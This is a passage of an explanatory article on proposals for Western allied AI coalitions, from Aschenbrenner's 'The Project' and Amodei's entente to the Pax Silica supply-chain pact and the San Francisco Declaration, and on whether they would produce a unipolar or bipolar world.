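# Allied AI coalitions: would pooling Western AI development create one dominant bloc or two rival ones?

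## What is an allied AI coalition, and what would count as unipolar or bipolar?

An allied AI coalition is a joint effort in which the United States and friendly governments develop the most advanced AI together, without China. Supporters often compare it to CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states share the cost of particle accelerators that few could afford alone. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a comparison with the F-35 fighter, a programme that the United States leads and its allies help fund, because CERN's research has little military use and adversaries can share it safely. Pooling could give one bloc control of the technology, a unipolar outcome, or push China into a matching effort and create two rival blocs, a bipolar one.

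### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that humans do, but definitions vary. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very capable AI, defines it as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. Many people use the term for something much easier to achieve, so two governments could agree to "build AGI" and later disagree about whether they had done it.

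Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. But in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes, takes its definition from existing US law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that humans set, including spam filters. An American official who proposes an alliance on super intelligence may therefore mean ordinary AI.

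Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. They measure it in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Belfield puts the training of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. He thought another ten-thousandfold rise was possible by 2030. A training run on that scale would take tens of millions of chips, about five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars. This expense is a large part of the case for pooling. The case assumes that more compute will keep producing better AI, and Belfield concedes that it would be much weaker if that stopped being true, or if better algorithms made up for smaller data centres.

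Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. Some developers publish their weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls a model open-weight when anyone on the internet can download its weights. Coalition members who want to stay ahead of China have to protect their weights from theft and agree not to publish them.

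An intelligence explosion is rapid progress that begins once AI does most AI research and each improved AI helps design a better one. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Together they determine how much a head start matters. If progress is slow, a rival six months behind can still compete. If it is very fast, six months might separate a human-level system from a superintelligent one, and the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else if it chooses. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the outcome depends on how fast progress runs, how long it lasts and how far the leading project can sustain it without outside help. Forethought acknowledges that nobody knows these quantities yet.

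### What each degree of coordination removes

Several companies now develop the most advanced AI, and they compete within countries and across borders. If the US government merged the leading American efforts into one national project, most of the rivalry between American firms would end. Some might survive, since teams inside one project can also race each other, as Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out. Ending the rivalry would also have drawbacks, because competitors inspect each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Regulators could also ease a race between separate companies without merging them. A national project would not change the rivalry with China, and it could create a new one with US allies. Belfield expects other states to fear that the project's owner would use advanced AI against them,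 and some of them to start their own projects in response.

An allied coalition is a way to deal with that fear. Partner states get a share in the project and a say in it, and in Forethought's version they agree to ban large training runs anywhere else on their territory. This ends the allies' rivalry over building AI but not the coalition's rivalry with China, which Forethought lists as a cost. Forethought judges a coalition of democracies more feasible and less prone to deadlock than a United Nations project, but also less legitimate and less likely to include China, "which could lead to racing or conflict".

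Belfield is more hopeful on this point. He ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, and the allied project came first on five, including safety, peacefulness and avoiding an adversarial race. It came second on security and last on feasibility. The ranks are his own judgement rather than measurements, and all three options are Western, so the comparison leaves out the option that would remove the rivalry altogether. An allied project may well look less threatening to Beijing than a purely American one, but Beijing could still see it as a threat.

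That option is a universal monopoly: one authority, accepted by all major powers including China, that alone may develop the most advanced AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a global project like this, with all other developers still restricted. It would end the rivalry between blocs, but it would require a level of coordination between states that the paper calls perhaps unprecedented. The project could also become more powerful than any single government that had joined it, and the struggle for control would then take place within the project. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of espionage and the military value of the technology.

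The word "coalition" also appears in plans to restrict AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a coalition of states, led jointly by the United States and China, to stop anyone from approaching superintelligence. Forethought would encourage China to join its allied project as a non-founding member, and would offer equity and cheap access to any country that stopped training frontier models, the most advanced ones of their day. If China accepted either offer, the coalition would be close to a universal monopoly that all the major powers accept.

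### Pacts, denial and joint development

Newspapers and officials call several different arrangements an AI alliance. One is a supply-chain pact, in which governments coordinate on chips, minerals and investment. They may agree on who builds which factories or who gets supplies first in a shortage, but their companies keep competing to build AI.

Under a shared denial policy, allies withhold technology from a rival. They can do this because the chip industry has chokepoints, steps controlled by so few firms or states that they can refuse to supply everyone else. ASML in the Netherlands supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, while the sensitive goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that restricts nuclear trade, each have 6 to 59 manufacturers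 worldwide.

Joint development goes further. Members build AI in one project, with common data centres and common decisions about what to release.

Any of these can exist without the others, and Belfield's scheme separates denial from development. His "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would deny advanced chips to any state without certified rules for frontier AI. His allied project to train the models is a separate institution, and a government could sign the chip agreement without funding the project. Forethought's plan combines them all. The United States would get priority access to cutting-edge chips, and suppliers would promise not to sell to countries that are not in good standing.

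These arrangements affect the balance of power differently. Denial lengthens a lead by slowing the rival, while joint development does so by speeding up the leader. A pact mostly protects the allies against shortages. Only joint development turns several developers into one. Even under very tight export controls, half a dozen Western companies could still be racing each other, and it would be odd to call them a single pole just because their governments block sales to the same rival.

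### How to count poles when states have allies

Polarity is the number of centres of power in the world: one in a unipolar system, two in a bipolar system, and more in a multipolar one. EA Forum's *Polarity* notes that some writers call anything that is not unipolar "multipolar", which would include a world of two blocs. Scholars also disagree about whether today's system has one pole, two or several, a question that *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* treats as unsettled.

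The usual way to count poles is to compare states one by one and see how many are much stronger than the rest. Poulshock (2019), in *The Foundations of Political Realism*, argues that this leaves out alliances. He gives the example of two imaginary worlds whose states match one for one in strength, yet one world is unipolar and the other bipolar because the states have allied differently. For Poulshock, a pole can be a single large state, a cluster of friendly states, or a hub with smaller partners.

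In an imaginary group of four states, A and D each have a strength of 4, and B and C each have a strength of 2. Strength might mean advanced chips, or money and talent for AI. Someone who counts only the strongest states will always find two poles, A and D.

| Alliances | Strength | Poles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4, 2, 2 | Two leading states, but B or C could tip the balance |
| B and C join A | 8 against 4 | One if A's bloc can overrule D, otherwise two unequal ones |
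| B joins A, C joins D | 6 against 6 | Two |

The middle row shows the allied coalition, with A as the hub and D as the rival outside it. Even if the coalition is twice as strong as D, D remains a pole unless the coalition can overrule it. A state with enough nuclear weapons, or with AI that is slightly worse but good enough, might hold out against a much larger bloc.

By one useful test, a system is bipolar if no third country can tip the balance by picking a side. Queen Mary University of London's *The return of major power war*, a short introduction for students, calls the Cold War bipolar for this reason. America's entry decided the result of both world wars, which made that system multipolar. By this test the first row of the table is hardly bipolar, since B can turn 4 against 4 into 6 against 4. AI may resemble that row more than a list of large economies suggests. The Netherlands and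 Taiwan are not superpowers, but a decision by either of them about who may buy its machines or chips could move the balance. The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, describes a bipolar system as one in which two superpowers are so strong that everyone else has to choose between them, but with chips the superpowers also have reason to court small states.

Alliances can also increase their members' combined power. In Poulshock's model, each unit of power a state gives up to help a partner adds more than one unit to the partner's power, and he sets that gain at two. Every state keeps 90 percent of its power and may use the other 10 percent to help partners. In the middle row, if A divides its help equally between B and C, and they give all of theirs to A, one round raises A from 4 to 4.4 and B and C from 2 to 2.2 each. D has no partner and stays at 4. The bloc has grown by a tenth,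 and at that rate it would double in a little over seven rounds.

This calculation is worth little as a forecast. Poulshock admits that he chose the multipliers because they seemed to produce the right behaviour, and a state without partners cannot grow at all in the model, whereas China has a large industry of its own. But the calculation does show why a count of poles that ignores alliances can quickly go out of date.

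### One pole outside, several hands inside

Under this definition, a hub can dominate its partners within a pole, or the members can share control, and the two arrangements look much the same to a state outside. Forethought's plan falls between them. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and so decide most questions alone, but the largest decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. With nine founders, any four of America's eight partners could block such a decision. According to the overview in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), this split is meant to give partners a real say over a small number of decisions while the US runs the project day to day.

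This sharing protects members from each other but does little to reassure Beijing. *AGI and World Government* argues that a project run by several governments is less likely to produce a dictatorship, because the others can resist a member that turns authoritarian. It also argues that outsiders would find a consortium harder to restrain than a single country, because it has more military power, could contain the whole chip supply chain and leaves fewer potential opponents.

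A pole made of allies can also lose members. If B leaves the coalition in the table and joins D, the balance shifts from 8 against 4 to 6 against 6. The world then has two equal blocs instead of one dominant one, even though no state's own strength has changed.

### Two predictions

People who expect a coalition to dominate start from its lead, meaning the number of months the rival needs to reach what the leader can do today. If the allies pooled their chips in one project, it might move faster than any of them could alone, leaving China further behind. Forethought argued in a 2024 note that speeding up early can reduce racing, because a project with a long lead has time to pause at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence.

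The opposing prediction is that China would respond. It could merge its own developers, try harder to steal weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the coalition's chips, while bureaucracy slows the joint project down. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe and respond in kind. Forethought called the overall effect very unclear, but its best guess was that racing between the United States and China would probably intensify, and that merging the Western projects would not much improve America's chances of reaching AGI first. Like the optimists, Forethought reasoned from incentives and had no earlier merged AI project to check its prediction against.

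Both predictions assume that China is racing, or soon will be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes people who see AI as a winner-take-all game and fear "utter strategic subordination" if a rival reaches superintelligence first. It also cites the researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh, who held that there was no real US–China race at the time and that private American interests had used the story of one to attract resources and weaken regulation. If he was right, a coalition formed to win such a race might start one.

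Both predictions can also come true. For example, China could double its spending in response to a coalition and still fall from six months behind to twelve. Whether that world is unipolar or bipolar would depend on how much AI can change in twelve months.

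## Who has proposed a coalition, and what would be pooled?

Proposals for democracies to pool their strength in AI predate ChatGPT. In 2020 Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine, two American foreign-policy writers, proposed in *Foreign Affairs* a club of a dozen "techno-democracies" that would coordinate on technology. The US National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, went into more detail in its final report of March 2021. It recommended that the United States build a coalition of allies on emerging technology and persuade the Netherlands and Japan to keep their advanced chipmaking equipment from China. Both proposals concerned research, standards and supply chains, and neither called for the allies to build AGI together.

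### A merged project with two circles of partners

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a coalition in "The Project", part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He presented his plan mainly as a forecast. He thought the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether people liked it or not, because it would never let a start-up develop superintelligence.

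The project would begin in the United States. Aschenbrenner expected the government to work with the AI laboratories much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than nationalise them outright. This might be a joint venture between the government, the big cloud companies and the laboratories, which would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the data centres would be in the United States. Congress and even the vice president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, so he suggested that the Senate should confirm this project's senior officials. After the most dangerous period, companies would develop civilian uses, much as Boeing went from building bombers to building the 707 airliner.

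His main reason was security. He believed that Chinese intelligence could easily steal weights from private laboratories, and that no company could stop a determined state without the government's help. Protecting the weights would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and guards around the data centres. He thought the need for this security alone justified a government project.

Aschenbrenner also wanted to put superintelligence under the institutions that already control nuclear weapons, since a chief executive who commanded it might be able to overthrow the government. He argued that a merged project could choose to slow down and "spend some of our lead" on safety, while competing companies might each skip precautions for fear of falling behind. He was not confident that the government would handle this competently, but he thought the alternative was worse.

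Allies would form an inner circle. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on nuclear weapons, never to use them against each other, and to use them against anyone else only if both consented. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Japan and South Korea would bring their parts of the chip supply chain, and NATO members and other close democracies would bring a broader industrial base. These partners would give the project more money and talent, and control of the whole supply chain. They could also act as a check on how the United States used the technology.

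Other countries might contribute too. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht suggests Australia, Canada and Norway as attractive places for data centres, and Canada and Britain as sources of technical talent. He thinks Europe has an unrivalled economic and industrial base but lacks the most important assets, a frontier laboratory and the compute to train its models.

Aschenbrenner is much less clear about who would command the project. The Quebec model implies that a partner could veto an attack on an outsider. But everything he writes about the chain of command concerns American institutions, and he wants the computing clusters on American soil. The partners would not physically control the machines, so a British or Japanese veto would depend on the United States keeping a promise. He wrote that hardly anyone had worked out how the checks and balances would function.

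The outer circle would be much larger and would include non-democracies. Aschenbrenner borrows here from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with these countries and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up any superintelligence project of their own, make commitments about the safe use of AI, and accept restrictions on uses with military potential. The United States would enforce these rules where necessary. Aschenbrenner says it would have to stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from developing new weapons with superintelligence.

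Aschenbrenner's plan also included an offer to China, but only late in the race. In another essay in Situational Awareness, he argued that the democracies needed a lead of about two years because they might have to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that their systems were safe. With a lead of only two months, they would fall behind if they paused. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits. In return, China would accept the non-proliferation regime and its safety rules. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to agree because it would know that it had lost, and he hoped the offer would prevent a last-ditch attack on the Western projects.

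He argues against negotiating with China first by comparing AI with the arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals, but each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would have gained either side little. A ban on superintelligence would be more like disarmament down to almost nothing. A country that secretly restarted its programme could be decisively ahead within months, and every other country would know it. This argument depends on a fast takeoff. With a slow one, cheating would gain a country much less and a treaty would be easier to keep.

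### An entente that leaves the companies separate

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a looser coalition, which he called an "entente strategy". He expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace, and he thinks it could help dictators with propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when what he calls "powerful AI" arrives.

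Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. He asks for close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments, but does not list the members or ask the laboratories to merge. In practice, the members would share these restrictions and a military aim, and Western companies could keep racing each other.

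The coalition would then use its lead to build what Amodei calls robust military superiority, "the stick", and to offer the benefits of powerful AI, "the carrot", to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. As these countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would be better off taking the same bargain, giving up competition with the democracies to receive all the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent. Amodei thinks this might turn even a temporary lead into a durable one, a result he calls an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

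Both men would make China an offer from a position of strength, but on different terms. Aschenbrenner would promise to stay out of China's internal affairs. Amodei's offer is part of a strategy to promote democracy, in which democratic governments would provide information and AI services that autocracies cannot block. He imagines dissidents being advised by an AI with superhuman skill at the work of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Chinese leaders could reasonably see this as a plan to replace them, which would make the offer hard to accept even if they were losing.

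The term "entente" came from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organisation, which Amodei said laid out roughly the same strategy. The physicist Max Tegmark soon attacked the idea in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling it contrary to American security interests. Transformer, an AI newsletter, noted that Anthropic was raising money at the time and that readers could see Amodei's essay as an elaborate sales pitch, though the newsletter's writer thought there was more to it.

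In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei again wants the United States and its democratic allies to achieve predominance in powerful AI, so that they can defend themselves against autocracies, contain them and limit their worst abuses. He is blunter than before about denying China hardware. He would sell the Chinese Communist Party no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres, and he calls this perhaps the most important single action available, because he thinks China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and expects the critical period for powerful AI to fall within those years.

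He also gives much more attention to what democracies might do. He ranks democracies that compete in AI second among threats, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of both non-democratic countries with large data centres and AI companies. Dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, some of whom might refuse, but with AI a handful of people could run a surveillance system or an army of drones. Amodei therefore wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and he wants careful oversight of fully autonomous weapons.

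In the January essay, Amodei also doubts some people's hope that a balance of power between two equal blocs would keep everyone safe. He argues that even if neither bloc could conquer the other, each could use AI to repress its own population, which would have no comparable AI to resist with. He thinks a stable bipolar world could still be a disaster for people living under an autocracy.

### Shared defence or an American crash programme

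*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), a Hoover Institution report published in December 2024, brought the idea closer to official Washington. It argued that the United States must start working "very hard" with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. Its subtitle, "Threat Assessment and Coalition Defense", has a different emphasis from Aschenbrenner's merged laboratory, because allies can study threats and defend against them together while each country's companies keep building their own models. Two of the report's four authors, Schmidt and Jason Matheny, had served on the 2021 commission, and Matheny was by then the head of RAND.

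Two weeks earlier the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a project without allies, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission asked for multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the highest priority in defence procurement. It described AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

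The commission's recommendation would produce a different outcome from Aschenbrenner's plan, although the comparison with the Manhattan Project can make them sound alike. Under the commission's programme, American companies would receive American money, and allies would have no share in the result and no vote on its use. Britain, Japan and others would still have the fear that a coalition is supposed to remove. The original Manhattan Project was not purely American, since British scientists joined it under the Quebec Agreement.

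An American project would still depend on foreign suppliers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that Taiwan does most of the manufacturing and packaging of AI chips, and that moving these supply chains to the United States would take years. It also warns that China could hide devices for spying or sabotage in components from the existing supply chain. Even a government that builds AGI alone would therefore need a great deal of cooperation from its allies and would have reason to police their factories.

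### What laboratories and researchers proposed in 2026

Anthropic published its own plan, *2028*, in May 2026. It contains two scenarios for the competition with China, and in the one Anthropic prefers, the United States and its allies lead by 12 to 24 months. At the time, Anthropic put American models at least several months ahead. To extend this lead, it wants tighter export controls, including on Chinese companies' use of data centres in other countries, and it wants the US government to promote exports of American AI. It also wants action against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories open thousands of fake accounts to collect these answers from American models.

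In this plan, the allies would make parts of the chips, help keep the chips from China, buy American AI and help set the rules, but they would not help build the models. In Anthropic's good scenario, every frontier laboratory is in the United States, and nothing in the plan would give the Dutch or Japanese government a say over what those laboratories develop. The plan would offer China talks on AI safety. Anthropic already supports such talks but expects them to be most productive when the United States is far ahead. Anthropic is one of the American laboratories that would benefit from weaker Chinese competition.

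In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further than his company had, proposing a global coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. He thinks two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, would be a good start on the American side. Members would also coordinate their AI safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits, and help each other if it caused mass unemployment. For their mutual defence, they would work together to ensure they had enough cyberdefences, drones and classified computing power, and would share intelligence that AI collects.

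This goes well beyond a supply-chain pact but includes no joint laboratory. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so there would be no common command of the kind Aschenbrenner wanted.

The terms of entry also changed. In the 2024 proposal, a country would receive the benefits in exchange for supporting a strategy to promote democracy. In the 2026 version, it would have to meet the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Democracies would join first, then less naturally aligned countries, and ideally the whole world. China could in principle join, but it would have to dismantle much of the surveillance system that Amodei describes in his January essay. If it refused, the coalition would try to contain and outcompete it. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei turned to slowing AI development, including through global cooperation.

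Cuéllar, Matheny and Fontaine, who had all proposed alliances of this kind before, commented on drafts of the June essay. Much of the recent support for a coalition comes from a small group of people who read and advise one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the same conclusion separately.

According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Amodei published his essay on June 11, and on June 12 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A restriction on all foreign users affects those in London as well as those in Shanghai. A coalition that shares AI among its members would need to give users in other member countries access.

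Proposals for allies to train a model together come mostly from researchers, and neither Anthropic's plan nor Amodei's includes this. Belfield proposes an allied public-private partnership, and the philosopher William MacAskill has suggested an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international consortium that ran the first commercial satellite network. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) lists contributors from universities and institutes in Germany, Sweden, France, Canada and South Korea, so interest in joint projects extends beyond Americans.

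In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared Aschenbrenner's predictions with events up to May 21, 2026, and found no merger of the laboratories, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies. He also found that export controls had loosened, while most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure were doing much better. Dubach looked at what governments had done, so some official may still have proposed a joint project. Aschenbrenner's dates for such a project also run to 2028.

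The main proposals differ most in what the allies would share and in who would be in charge:

| Proposal | Members | What they would share | Who would command | Offer to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Project (June 2024) | United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, NATO and other close democracies | Money, talent, chips and one merged project | US government, with a Quebec-style agreement on use | Once the US is clearly winning: non-interference and peaceful benefits, in return for non-proliferation and safety rules |
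| The entente (October 2024) | A coalition of democracies | A secure supply chain, denial of chips to adversaries, military superiority | No common command; companies stay separate | All the benefits, if it stops competing |
| "Manhattan Project-like program" (November 2024) | United States only | Nothing with allies | US government | None |
| Allied public-private partnership (2025) | United States and allies | The training of frontier models | United States in the lead | No place in the project |
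| Anthropic's preferred scenario (May 2026) | United States and allied democracies | Export controls and a market for American AI | American companies build the models under US policy | Talks on AI safety, preferably from a large lead |
| Amodei's global coalition (June 2026) | Democracies first, then any country that meets the standards | Chips, chipmaking equipment, safety rules, defence and economic benefits | Each country governs itself | Membership, if it meets the standards |

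## How much of such a coalition exists at the end of 2026?

By December 2026 no group of governments had announced a joint project to build frontier AI. The United States had brought about two dozen governments into a pact on the AI supply chain, and China had founded an international AI organization. Washington mainly offers its partners a chance to buy American products and attract investment, on terms it can change.

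### Selling American AI to partners

American policy toward friendly countries used to rely more on restriction. In October 2022 the Biden administration limited exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and coordinated the limits with the Netherlands and Japan. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers with different access to AI chips. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were in the second tier. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026), all three objected to the idea of having to stay at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

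The Trump administration turned instead to selling American AI abroad. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed exporting the "full stack" of American AI, from chips to models and applications, to countries willing to join what it called America's AI alliance. The Commerce Department runs the resulting American AI Export Program, in which groups of companies put together packages for foreign buyers.

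Foreign companies have little part in the alliance. Some firms had advised the Commerce Department to let trusted foreign vendors join the groups, but the Atlantic Council found that non-American companies appeared to be ineligible. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, announced a separate initiative to bring partner countries' companies into the American stack. The department's guidance, published the next month, did not mention the initiative. A country can therefore join an alliance of this kind without helping to design any of the AI it receives.

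### Pax Silica

The nearest thing to a formal coalition is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in Washington on December 12, 2025, under Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs. Seven countries signed the founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, according to *US-Led AI Supply Chain Coalition Resolves to Pursue Cooperation*, a report from South Korea's public broadcaster, KBS World. Taiwan, Canada and the European Union came as guests.

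Qatar and the Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. The Diffusion Rule had put India and the Emirates in its second tier, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, called the new approach a "volte-face". It noted in March that Washington was promising trusted partners access to the full AI stack and had so far attached no licensing requirements.

The largest expansion came at a second summit in June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports nine new parties. They included some that had hesitated, among them the European Union, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, according to the Swedish trade site Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American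 technology think tank, lists 25 signatories by August.

Joining was easy because members promise very little. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, which is a few hundred words long, governments "encourage" efforts to work together, "seek" ways to make supply chains safer, "intend" to strengthen cooperation, and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology. They commit no money and set no deadlines, voting rules or penalties. On export controls, they recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies", which leaves each government with its own policy. Nothing in the text would prevent the Netherlands from selling China a machine against Washington's wishes.

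The declaration's one opening for joint development is its list of areas where members might work together, which includes "frontier foundation models" (the most advanced general-purpose AI models) and compute. But a government could partner on frontier models either by training one with its allies or by buying a subscription to an American one, and the declaration covers both.

The pact had produced little by the middle of the year. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, lists a training scheme with Stanford University, a pilot project to modernise ports and customs in Panama, a proposed industrial park in the Philippines, and a fund that would combine money from Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the United Arab Emirates' Mubadala. He found no clear public-private partnerships yet to support these aims, and urged Washington to announce some by the pact's first anniversary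 in December.

Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, still considers Pax Silica the best available way to keep America's technological lead. He acknowledges the complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but he sees an advantage in Washington making a separate agreement with each partner, because it can ask one for minerals and another for chip factories. But the partners make few commitments to each other, so the coalition would have few ties left if its members lost confidence in the United States.

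At the June summit, a looser group of 35 countries, including some outside Pax Silica, also signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. They committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This is far from the shared safety rules that Amodei wants his coalition to have.

### China's organization and the demand to choose

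In July 2026 Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier in Shanghai. Xi used the launch to promote China's open-weight models as an alternative to American influence. Because anyone can download these models, Beijing can offer them to poorer countries at little cost to itself. But openness may have limits in China too, since officials were considering restricting foreign access to some of the country's best models.

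In August, Reuters described a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the June statement (*US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, The Straits Times). The letter would tell them they could not combine Pax Silica with membership in "duplicative initiatives" that made conflicting demands. The draft did not name China, but an American official speaking anonymously to Reuters did, and added that "you can't have it both ways".

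There is no sign that the State Department sent the draft letter. It was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department intended to send it or whether the text might change first. The department refused to comment on what it called purportedly leaked documents. The letter is good evidence of what some officials wanted in the summer of 2026, but it did not bind members.

Kazakhstan was the only country that Reuters knew to have joined both groups. American officials had celebrated its accession to Pax Silica in June because it has large reserves of critical minerals, which are needed to make advanced electronics. At least one later list of the Chinese organization's members also includes Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica.

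This makes the threat awkward to carry out. The Atlantic Council argued that Australia and India alone could not supply the minerals Pax Silica needs. If Washington expelled Kazakhstan, it would give up a supplier it had just recruited and leave China as the obvious buyer. Kazakhstan would lose access to the investment projects that members share, but it could still sell to neighboring China.

Other governments may prefer Kazakhstan's approach. According to *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington reported in September that many middle powers were not choosing sides in the debate over AI regulation and were "joining everything". The newspaper had an obvious interest in this finding, but it came from an American think tank. As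 long as countries can join both organizations, their memberships can overlap. The organizations would become something like two blocs if Washington enforced the letter, or if Beijing began to make similar demands.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, Helberg gathered a smaller group in San Francisco for what the State Department called a founders' retreat. The seven founders of Pax Silica and the next three countries to join, India, Qatar and the Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity.

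The signatories specify what they want to protect, according to Sean Tseng's report in The Epoch Times, one of the fullest accounts of the text. The first category is sensitive technologies, which include goods, software, materials and knowledge. A technology counts as sensitive if "hostile actors" who stole or acquired it would gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories. This definition seems broad enough to include model weights. The second category is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks.

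The declaration does not name China. According to a footnote, some signatories still use the term "artificial intelligence" where the American government now uses "super intelligence", so the declaration covers AI in general.

The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists five working groups that the State Department proposed: policies that favour innovation, AI adoption in important industries, supply chain cooperation, "safe harbours" and security hubs for supply chains, and AI security and resilience. None of the five is assigned to build or train AI, though a security group could one day help members protect model weights from theft, which any joint project would need.

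In practice, the signatories agreed to set up working groups and to cooperate in enforcing each country's own rules, though some passages sound like a defence treaty. The signatories declare that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all" and call for coordinated efforts against economic coercion. The Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* suggests that the real test will be whether partners get better access to chips, minerals and energy infrastructure.

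Helberg told the Financial Times that he expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026), but it is unclear whether they did.

Beijing's reply was restrained. On November 16, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was "a shared asset of humanity" and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive groups. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that she was asked whether the agreement could affect the meeting between Trump and Xi later that week, and said only that the two governments remained in communication about it. Eight days later, however, Science and Technology Daily called the pact's principles "feeble". It quoted Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, which had pointed out in January,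 before anyone had proposed working groups, that Pax Silica had no mechanism to carry out its principles.

### A rule made in Washington

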